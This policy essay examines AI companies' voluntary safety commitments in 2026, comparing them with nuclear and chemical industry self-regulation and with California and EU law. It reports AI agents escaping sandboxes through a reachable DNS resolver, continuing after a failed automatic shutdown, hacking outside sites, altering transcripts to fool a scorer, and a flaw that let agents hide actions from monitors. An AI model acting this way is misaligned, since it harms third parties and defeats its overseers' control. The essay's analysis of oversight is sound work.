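Scoring companies on what they publish can make them look worse than they are. The companies promised to report on their models' abilities and limits, but not to publish proof that they were keeping their other commitments. A company may protect its weights well but not say how, since a detailed description would help a thief. The eleven zeros therefore mean that those companies published nothing convincing, and some of them may have good security. But secrecy is only a partial excuse, because for each of the three questions about weights, at least one company had published enough to get the point,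 so the others could presumably have disclosed something too.

The same method can also be too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for making AI-generated media identifiable, many of them because they made no image or audio models. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they would probably have done so without a commitment, because this information also helps them sell the models.

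A published rule may also have no effect inside the company. In early 2025, someone scoring AI companies on their published rules would have given OpenAI credit for its rule against flattery, even though none of its launch checks tested for flattery.

These errors could make the ranking badly wrong even if the average score is about right, because a careful but secretive company loses points while a careless company with a good policy department gains them. Checking whether a company's score is accurate requires looking inside the company, and METR's view of Anthropic's monitoring became less favourable when it did so.

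### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index is more recent and relies less on public documents, since the institute also surveys the companies. For the summer 2026 edition, seven experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators in six areas and graded nine companies. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades.

| Company | Overall grade (score) | Grade for safety frameworks |
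|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F |

The table comes from the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but the drop may mean very little, because OpenAI scored 2.28 and a C+ starts at 2.3 on the usual American scale.

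The index's reviewers grade companies against their own idea of good safety practice, so it is not really an audit of promises, and a company can fail without having broken one. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores also don't certify how safely a particular model behaves in use. The institute campaigns for stricter AI rules, and one reviewer runs an advocacy group with similar aims. This is a reason to give the specific findings, which a reader can check, more weight than the letter grades.

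Several of those findings concern who can stop a release. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews dangerous capabilities. It is unclear which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could stop a release over its executives' objections. Nothing at xAI ties release decisions to whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. That would mean xAI could follow its framework exactly, find a dangerous capability and release the model anyway.

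The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because the company runs so many evaluations. The reviewers used evidence up to 3 June 2026. By then, a team at OpenAI had known for about a week that agents were getting onto the internet without permission, but this was not public, so the Institute could not have known that some of OpenAI's tests had become a hazard to other people. The Institute did advise OpenAI to evaluate the risks of using models internally before such use became widespread.

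### Rewriting the promise to stop

Companies have weakened the most valuable part of their safety frameworks, the promise to stop. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all diluted or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. Some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

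Anthropic's case is the best known. In early 2026, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it withdrew the unconditional form of its 2023 promise to pause. It argued that if one careful developer stops while others continue, less careful developers take the lead and nobody is safer.

This can be read as Anthropic learning from experience. Nobody had tried to run a company under such a policy in 2023, and a promise that Anthropic expected to break would have been worse than a weaker one it intended to keep. The current framework also includes commitments to outside audits, and it has the highest rating of the nine in the index.

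The other reading is that Anthropic loosened the rule just as the rule was about to matter. Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, so their existence wasn't new information when it made the change. The index's reviewers call this kind of revision a "moving goalpost" and want Anthropic to reverse it.

On the pause, the second reading seems closer to the truth. Anthropic's argument about competitors may well be correct, but it is a reason not to rely on any company to stop voluntarily, as critics of self-regulation also argue. If Anthropic is right, its original promise was never going to work, however sincerely the company meant it.

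In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI similarly reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would publicly announce any adjustment. This is better than quietly ignoring a rule, but it means that the least careful developer can influence OpenAI's safety requirements.

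In August 2026, OpenAI's tests indicated that Astra, a model it was about to release, might have "critical" hacking abilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. OpenAI had promised to halt development at that level. It tightened its internal security requirements and slowed some of its training, while its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that new models would still arrive soon. By December it was selling a later version of Astra.

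None of this proves that OpenAI broke its promise. Closer testing might show that a model that may be critical is not, and the framework allows work to continue once the right safeguards are in place. But OpenAI sets the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether its safeguards are good enough, and it also earns money from the model.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the index's reviewers, believes that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The weakened pledges are worrying, but they don't establish that, because a company that no longer promises to pause alone may still do so.

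The revised frameworks cover more dangers but commit the companies to less when they find one. Google DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company, and Meta's has provisions on loss of control. These additions are useful because much of the trouble in 2026 occurred during internal use.

Companies have also reversed other voluntary rules. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all used to ban military uses of their models, but gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

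### OpenAI's two pauses

The best evidence in OpenAI's favour is that it did stop some of its work, twice, without a regulator ordering it to.

| | First pause | Second pause |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The attack on Hugging Face | An agent's escape on 20 September |
| Began | Late July | 20 or 25 September |
| Announced | 18 August | 25 September |
| Stopped | Reinforcement learning for the latest models meant for release | Training, evaluations and tool use for the most capable models |
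| Ended | After two weeks, except for the largest planned run | 1 October |

OpenAI first halted jobs in its research cluster in which advanced models might run code. For two weeks, it then suspended reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks, on its latest models meant for release. When it announced the suspension on 18 August, some of the work had resumed, but the largest planned run was still on hold. Smaller runs and evaluations continued. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) described the change as a slowdown, which is probably more accurate than "suspension".

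The new precautions were expensive. OpenAI estimated that monitoring would add about 20% to the computing used by the activity being monitored. It slowed down even though some of its investors were reportedly disappointed with its revenue growth then, which suggests that it cared about more than speed.

Commenters on OpenAI's announcement asked what evidence would let anyone outside the company confirm that it had finished strengthening its defences. One suspected that companies might start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly, and an outsider would have struggled to distinguish such an excuse from a real safety concern.

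About a month later, on 20 September, an agent that was supposed to be offline found during an information-search task that it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that translates website names into numerical addresses. It used the resolver to send questions to a public chatbot (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). Kahn concludes that the August improvements were not enough, and OpenAI admitted to a gap in its network restrictions.

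The response was in some ways better than in July. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown did not work, and the agent carried on for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually. This was the first escape OpenAI reported after announcing its reforms. If the alert counted as severe, the company missed its new 30-minute deadline for pausing by about two hours.

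OpenAI published a report five days after this escape, far sooner than it had for earlier incidents. It decided to start a new training run rather than resume training the model involved. OpenAI said it would restart "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It also expected to have to pause again in future.

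The second pause was broader than the first but also short. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts it at 11 days, counting from the escape, but it lasted only six days from the announcement. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their sandboxes, and they found previously unknown flaws. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI fixed these flaws and barred internet access before resuming training. It also found and reported a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, which helped the tool's other users.

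The pauses show that OpenAI will give up some speed for safety after something has visibly gone wrong. The frameworks are supposed to make a company stop earlier, when its tests reveal a danger and before anyone gets hurt, but both pauses followed an escape. OpenAI also decided alone when to restart, and after the first pause it restarted before it had done enough.

### What the companies disclosed and whom they let in

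Companies have also told the public a good deal that they could have kept quiet. OpenAI published a detailed technical report and Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts, though California's reporting law required neither. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Reuters. Many of them might never have found out otherwise, though the number also shows how widespread the activity was.

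Companies were slow to disclose other incidents, notably Google with its three break-ins and OpenAI with the Australian one. Outsiders also found possible incidents before OpenAI had announced them. Transluce, an independent research firm, reported that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried to hack a US Department of Education website. It also found signs of an attempt to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not confirmed the first, and Kahn got no reply about the second. Transluce could be wrong about whose agents they were, but when disclosure is voluntary, the public has to wait for the company to confirm or deny it.

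Access for outside investigators has grown as well. METR has run trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, according to The Decoder. xAI, which received a failing grade in the index, is not on that list. Such gaps are predictable when companies choose whether to invite investigators, because those that most need inspection have the least reason to ask for it.

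In a trial earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research used such access to find several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. Reuters reports that OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood had not verified this. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting experts who found a serious vulnerability, but the public still has only the company's word that it is fixed.

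On 12 September Altman promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. If OpenAI keeps that promise, evaluators could check repairs themselves.

OpenAI's earlier promises about its safety staff are a reason for caution. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. In TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson denied this, saying that the team still existed and that its research leaders all reported to the head of safety. The two accounts may describe the same arrangement, since a company can move a team's work to several groups without formally closing the team.

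In 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work on controlling future AI systems and pledged 20% of its computing power to the team. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". TNW reports that a successor team lasted 16 months, until February 2026. The 20% pledge was unusually specific for a voluntary commitment, but that was little use once OpenAI had dissolved the team.

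### Three dismissals

On 1 October, the day OpenAI resumed training, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. The third was Jasmine Wang, a programme manager.

OpenAI accuses the three safety researchers it fired of mishandling sensitive information in breach of clear policies, but it has not published the details. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, and that it did not connect the dismissals with METR or Hugging Face. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about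 safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and added, "Talking to METR was my job." Korbak, Wang and Balesni defend each case in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They argue that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was writing its policies as it went along, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping models easy to monitor. According to the letter, board members and senior executives knew about this work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

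OpenAI had given Jasmine Wang access to an executive's email for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove the access, but it did not. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes. The three also deny leaking a story to the news site The Information about Astra being harder to monitor. They say the story harmed their own work.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. The letter is more detailed, but its writers have an obvious interest in defending themselves, and an employer often can't discuss personnel matters in public. OpenAI also has good reasons to be strict about information. The White House commitments include guarding against insider threats, and Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI no point on that commitment. A company that disciplines staff for carelessness with secrets may be keeping that commitment while making it harder to keep another,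 openness to outside evaluators.

The effect on remaining employees is much the same whichever account is true. Korbak and colleagues report that their former coworkers have become afraid to speak up. They also worry that OpenAI may use the dismissals to justify giving METR less access. The first claim is plausible because an employee who sees METR's main contact escorted out of the building without a specific explanation will probably be more careful about what to tell METR. Self-regulation relies on such employees more than government inspection would, because employees are often the only people who know that a company has ignored its own rules.

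OpenAI could repair some of this without discussing the three cases. The letter asks the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Staff would then know what they may share with METR, and outsiders would have a way to judge the next dispute.

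## When self-regulation has worked in other industries

AI companies have kept their promises unevenly, but that doesn't have to mean they acted in bad faith. Even a careful, honest company can take too little care if it weighs precautions only against its own losses from an accident, when most of the damage would fall on other people.

Suppose an accident would do harm worth H, and the company would bear a share λ (lambda) of that harm through lawsuits, repairs and lost customers. A precaution costs c and lowers the probability of the accident by Δp. Society as a whole gains from the precaution if

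Δp × H > c

The company saves only its own share of the harm, so it gains only if

λ × Δp × H > c

Suppose a precaution costs a company $50 million and cuts the chance of a $20 billion accident by one percentage point, and the company would bear a tenth of the harm. On average, the precaution prevents $200 million of harm, four times its cost. But it saves the company only $20 million, so the company declines to take it. The company would have to bear at least a quarter of the harm for the precaution to pay for itself.

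It is quite plausible that a company would pay for as little as a tenth of the harm from a very large accident. A company with $2 billion in assets can't pay for more than a tenth of a $20 billion accident, whatever a court decides. Victims may also never find out who harmed them.

Competition adds the cost of delay. If the precaution also delays a launch and the company loses $150 million to rivals, its total cost rises to $200 million. Even a company that expected to pay for all of the harm would then only break even. Most of that $150 million is not a loss to society, because the rivals make the sales instead. Each company would lose much less if all of them had to take the same precaution, so a company may sincerely want a common rule and still refuse to go first. August (2026) writes in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* that no company can afford to stop first. That is a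 little too strong, since OpenAI did pause twice, though both pauses were short.

The calculation changes again if one company's accident hurts its competitors. Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often bears the cost of a failure to self-regulate. Suppose the companies together would bear 30% of the harm, because customers and politicians would turn against all of them. The precaution would then cost $50 million and save the industry $60 million. The companies would be better off if they all took it, although none would take it alone.

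An industry body can help here, but it needs some power over its members, because each member still does best if the others pay for precautions and it doesn't. In this example, a penalty of more than $30 million for skipping the precaution would be enough.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and the industry's own polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In October 1989 the main American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

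The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but it set no targets for results. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much, so a company could have complied by using less office paper. Companies chose their own goals, assessed their own progress once a year and sent in the results, signed by the chief executive. No outsider had to check them. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

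*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether self-regulation worked, using factories' reports of their toxic releases. American factories above a certain size have had to file these reports with the government since 1987. The study covered 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, up to 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business.

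Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others in the same line of business. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but members improved more slowly than non-members. After 1990, non-members began improving faster, while members kept roughly their earlier pace.

The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, though that test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more accurately than other firms, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

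Emissions are also a poor measure of the risk of accidents like the one at Bhopal. Accidents are too rare to compare in this way, so the programme may have made plants safer without affecting the emissions figures. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which investigated the 2010 disaster in the Gulf of Mexico, viewed Responsible Care more favourably. It cited evidence that executives of leading firms put pressure on laggards at industry meetings. They probably did, but King and Lenox found no effect on pollution.

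The industry later dropped some of the features criticised in the study. By 2002 it had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The study is therefore evidence about the early, unenforced version of Responsible Care, not about how well the later one worked.

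### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. By December the American utilities that ran nuclear plants had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. They wanted safer plants, but they also hoped to avoid tougher government regulation.

Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* describes the US nuclear industry's self-regulation after the Three Mile Island accident as a surprising success. The title refers to the fact that any one utility could then ruin the rest.

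INPO's inspections were much more demanding than a form signed by a chief executive. The Deepwater Horizon commission reported in 2011 that a team of about 20 people visited each of the 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other utilities for that one visit. The team spent two weeks studying the site's data, two weeks at the site, and a week or two writing its report. INPO matched industry salaries, which a government agency often can't do, and had a budget of $99 million in 2010.

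Each site got a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year INPO's president took the chief executives of all 26 utilities into a private room and read out everyone's grades. Any executive whose site got a 4 had to explain it to the others. A 5 meant shutting the plant, though no site had received one since the late 1980s. Rees calls this "management by embarrassment", according to Stoneturn Consultants' *From Three Mile Island to the Future* (2011).

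Bad grades also cost utilities money, because the company they jointly owned to insure their plants charged less for sites with top grades. No utility ever left INPO. One that did would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight from somewhere else, and would probably have lost its cover.

INPO became powerful partly through its handling of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems there, including staff asleep at work. INPO sent letters and more inspectors, with little success. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, then ordered the plant to shut down. The owner submitted a restart plan, but a panel of industry experts convened by INPO condemned it, and several executives lost their jobs in 1988.

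Peers had complained about the plant for years before the NRC closed it, though commentators usually credit INPO's influence. INPO knew what was wrong and the NRC had the power to act on it, so either one alone would probably have done less.

The nuclear industry's safety record improved greatly. Stoneturn Consultants found that the average radiation dose among exposed workers had fallen by more than 90% since Three Mile Island, and the number of emergency reactor shutdowns also fell. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to INPO. Every utility belonged to it, so nobody can compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did, and the NRC was regulating the same plants throughout.

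The system also missed some problems. In 2002 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio came close to a serious accident, and later reviews concluded that the operator and the NRC could have prevented the near miss by following established procedures. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, complained that the NRC had not verified 389 important safety improvements that operators said they had made.

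Outsiders have had trouble checking INPO because it keeps its grades secret. It argues that plant staff speak more freely that way, and in 1993 it won a nine-year lawsuit with the campaigner Ralph Nader over the issue. A review that the industry commissioned in 1985 proposed naming the best and worst plants, and the industry accepted every recommendation except that one. Rees obtained INPO's documents only because one nuclear operator, the Tennessee Valley Authority, is a federal agency that must answer freedom-of-information requests.

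### Insurers and electrical fires

According to Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, Underwriters Laboratories began in 1894 with funding from fire insurers because nobody else was testing whether new electrical devices would burn buildings down. The insurers had to pay for these accidents even though they did not cause them. The US workplace safety agency later wrote this private testing system into its rules.

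Insurers that cover buildings pay for much of the damage from electrical fires, so they have a reason to fund tests that a manufacturer might skip. They also need to know which products are dangerous. Electrical fires were common enough that insurers could learn this from their own claims, but a catastrophe that has never happened produces no claims.

### What the nuclear scheme had and the chemical one lacked

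Companies in both industries shared a reputation, which gave them a reason to act together. Jennifer Nash studied environmental codes across American trade associations and found that they took on this role only in industries that the public distrusted or considered inherently unsafe. A shared reputation helps explain why schemes begin, but not whether they work, since chemical companies also had one and their scheme achieved little at first.

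| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reputation | Yes, after Bhopal | Yes, after Three Mile Island |
| Inspection | Companies assessed themselves | Full-time inspectors and staff from other utilities |
| Penalty | Expulsion, never used | Exposure to peers, dearer insurance, possible loss of cover |
| Regulator behind the scheme | None with a role in it | The NRC, which could close a plant |

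King and Lenox made much the same comparison. They add that the nuclear industry had fewer companies and that regulation limited competition among them. They suggest that self-regulation needs penalties from "informed outsiders", people who know enough to judge a company but do not belong to the industry's own association. Because there are only two cases, and one industry had every advantage, nobody can tell which difference mattered most.

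Peach Bottom fits well with the theory in Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which argues that a regulator should start with persuasion and move up to warnings, fines and finally the loss of a licence if a company does not cooperate. The regulator rarely needs the harshest penalty, but companies take the persuasion seriously because they know the penalty exists.

The Deepwater Horizon commission gives two examples of voluntary schemes with little government oversight. In 2004 the US financial regulator let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme, then ended it in 2008 as "fundamentally flawed" after banks misjudged the housing market. Electric utilities wrote a voluntary plan for storing toxic coal ash, and the environmental regulator deferred to it. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of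 ash. The commission concluded that self-policing can supplement government oversight but can't replace it.

### How AI companies compare

AI companies share a reputation, at least in Washington. Senator Sanders sent one letter to three chief executives, and few of the politicians who reacted to the summer's break-ins distinguished careful companies from careless ones. In September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an industry standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed one in July.

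Some AI companies do not want to join forces. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, advised President Trump against the idea. The head of the Canadian developer Cohere accused the largest American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. An AI company may also hope to win customers from a rival after a scandal, so it is less exposed to its rivals' failures than a nuclear utility was.

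Another problem with relying on reputation is that a trade association can protect its members' good name by changing what people think instead of fixing what is wrong, as King and Lenox point out. A fishing cooperative that overfishes runs out of fish, but an industry that only wants to look safe can spend its money on public relations.

AI companies face more outside inspection than members of the early Responsible Care program did, but much less than INPO's members do. METR and a few other groups examine some AI companies, sometimes very critically, but only by invitation and never on a fixed schedule. A planned industry body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The companies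 hope to launch it by early 2027. Hassabis wants the industry to provide most of the money so that the body can hire first-rate technical staff, as INPO did.

Standards for testing before release would not have covered most of the break-ins, which happened while companies were testing or training models. An INPO-style inspector would have to visit the laboratory and look at the sandboxes.

AI companies are weakest on penalties. The planned authority's enforcement powers are still undecided, and the reported plans do not tie membership to insurance. A utility could hardly run a reactor without insurance, but an AI company that left the authority, or never joined, could apparently keep selling its models. Competition law may also limit how far members can punish one another. Insurers could in principle do for AI what they did for electrical devices, but they would need to know how often things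 go wrong, which they can't work out from the published incident counts.

The companies originally wanted federal oversight for the new body. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration might soon agree on a regulator modelled on FINRA, the body that oversees American stockbrokers. The draft executive order then did not get enough support within the administration, so the companies are going ahead without the government.

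FINRA works in large part because it answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which approves its rules, and because most brokers have to belong to it to do business. A voluntary body without a government agency above it lacks both features and looks more like the early Responsible Care.

Governments are involved to some extent. In October the White House and several leading companies released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which is also voluntary. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) calls it a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation. Britain's AISI wants to help develop technical standards but is "not seeking to mandate requirements" (AI Security Institute, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026). California and the European Union have binding rules, but neither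 has so far played the role the NRC did at Peach Bottom.

### Where the comparison fails

AI has even fewer leading developers than the nuclear industry had utilities, which ought to make cooperation easier, because in a small group one or two members may care enough about the result to contribute more than their share. But regulation had limited competition among the utilities, so they risked little by lending engineers to inspect one another's plants. An OpenAI engineer inspecting Google's laboratory would see what Google most wants to hide from OpenAI. AI companies would probably need permanent inspectors who work for none of them, and would lose some of the practical knowledge INPO gained from borrowing staff.

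AI also changes much faster than nuclear technology. INPO could inspect each nuclear plant every two years because plants stayed in one place and used a few known designs. Even the oil industry doubted it could copy this, since its rigs move and its methods keep changing. An AI model may be obsolete before a two-year inspection is due, and AISI reports that progress has already outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk. Inspectors could still check things that change more slowly, such as who can stop a test and whether a sandbox has a route to the internet.

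Nobody agrees on how to measure AI safety, and this is the hardest difference between AI and these other industries to overcome. INPO could count emergency shutdowns and measure radiation doses, and Underwriters Laboratories could see whether a device caught fire. The law made every large factory, whether or not it belonged to Responsible Care, publish its emissions in the same form, so King and Lenox could show that the program was not working.

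AI companies often do not record the small failures that would go into such a measure. August, who audits AI systems, describes a university chatbot that was meant to answer general questions, such as those about the academic calendar, but began opening students' personal records. The engineers noticed this in the access logs and fixed it, but made no official record because no rule required one. At a nuclear plant, a similar near miss could have been written up as a lesson, without the plant's name, on INPO's private website for every other operator to read.

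## The case for and against binding law

The incident in which a university chatbot opened students' records was not officially recorded because no rule required it. According to California officials, OpenAI also had no duty to tell the state about the largest AI incident of 2026, the break-in at Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which collects reports of serious AI incidents, told a state legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report, the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported.

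### What the law required in July

California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it. If somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
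- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm. The law reserves that term for risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of destroying over $1 billion of property, in one incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Tests designed to elicit this behaviour don't count.

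Nobody was hurt in July and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so only the clause on deception could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined its conditions in late July in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and concluded that OpenAI arguably did not have to report. They were unsure, among other things, whether the agents had deceived anyone, because no public account yet covered whether the agents had tried to hide their work.

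That doubt has been much weaker since August, when Wijk and colleagues reported that agents had altered at least 96 transcripts to fool a scorer. OpenAI could answer that the scorer did not exist and that the tampering never reached the logs its monitors read. But the law covers deceptive techniques used "to subvert" monitoring, which may well include failed attempts.

The law's exception for tests probably does not help OpenAI either. The text excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deception, and ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. Mission Local describes the exception more broadly, as covering any incident during an evaluation.

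Arnold and Llerena thought the increase in catastrophic risk would be the hardest condition to satisfy, and it still is. The law's list of catastrophic scenarios includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model that evades its developer's control. Both happened, though on a far smaller scale than the law describes. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets. Whether someone sees a large increase in risk depends on whether they think the same agents could have attacked a hospital or blame a leaky sandbox. The state's reading is defensible, but Snow gave that reading 16 days before the outside report on the altered transcripts came out.

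A mandatory report would not have revealed much anyway. It needs only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, and the state keeps it confidential. Members of the public can also report incidents through the portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, so Hugging Face could have tried to file a report itself.

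New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force in July. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's definition of an incident but is stricter in other ways, with a 72-hour deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The version the Senate first printed would have covered a model acting on its own "other than at the request of a user" if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That wording fits the July attack better because it requires neither deception nor an injury.

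Besides incident reports, SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain in it how the company handles catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of that risk, and it may not make materially misleading statements about that risk. The state can punish a company for breaking the rules in its framework, but the company chooses those rules, and the law doesn't specify how to isolate a hacking test. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the least a company must do under the law is "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

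An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits and a kill switch. Eight of the state's members of Congress objected that its concerns were "hypothetical", and Newsom vetoed it in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, now believes it would have covered the July incident. He is not a neutral judge, and an annual audit would probably have missed the unknown flaws in the package store. But an auditor might have noticed that supposedly separate sandboxes shared a login, or asked who had the power to stop a run.

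### Europe's powers and the exemption for research

The European Union has a much stronger law on paper. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*). A company with $50 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

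It is disputed whether those powers cover a company's own tests. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development that a company does before putting a model on the market. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* reports that some lawyers argue this exemption covers the summer's tests. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", so the Commission could reply that a test which reached third parties' servers took place in those conditions. The companies could answer that the phrase means only tests that were planned to run in the real world.

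The exemption also seems less likely to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offered to the public and which powered about 5% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The July attack happened three weeks before the Commission gained its new powers. That timing may complicate a case about the attack, but not one about OpenAI's September escape.

The exemption makes sense if a model can do little harm before its release. That was a reasonable assumption for a chatbot that nobody outside the company could use, but not for an agent that can reach the internet. If the lawyers are right, Europe's law is weakest before release, when most of the summer's break-ins happened.

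By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

### Why voluntary disclosure is not enough for the critics

The demands in Congress grew more urgent in late November, after Axios reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic feared the companies' strongest models could not be released safely. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona called for "safeguards and independent examiners in these companies, now", as Mills reported, and Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii thought waiting until next year was indefensible. The employees spoke anonymously, which makes their fears hard to assess, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later confirmed part of the reporting.

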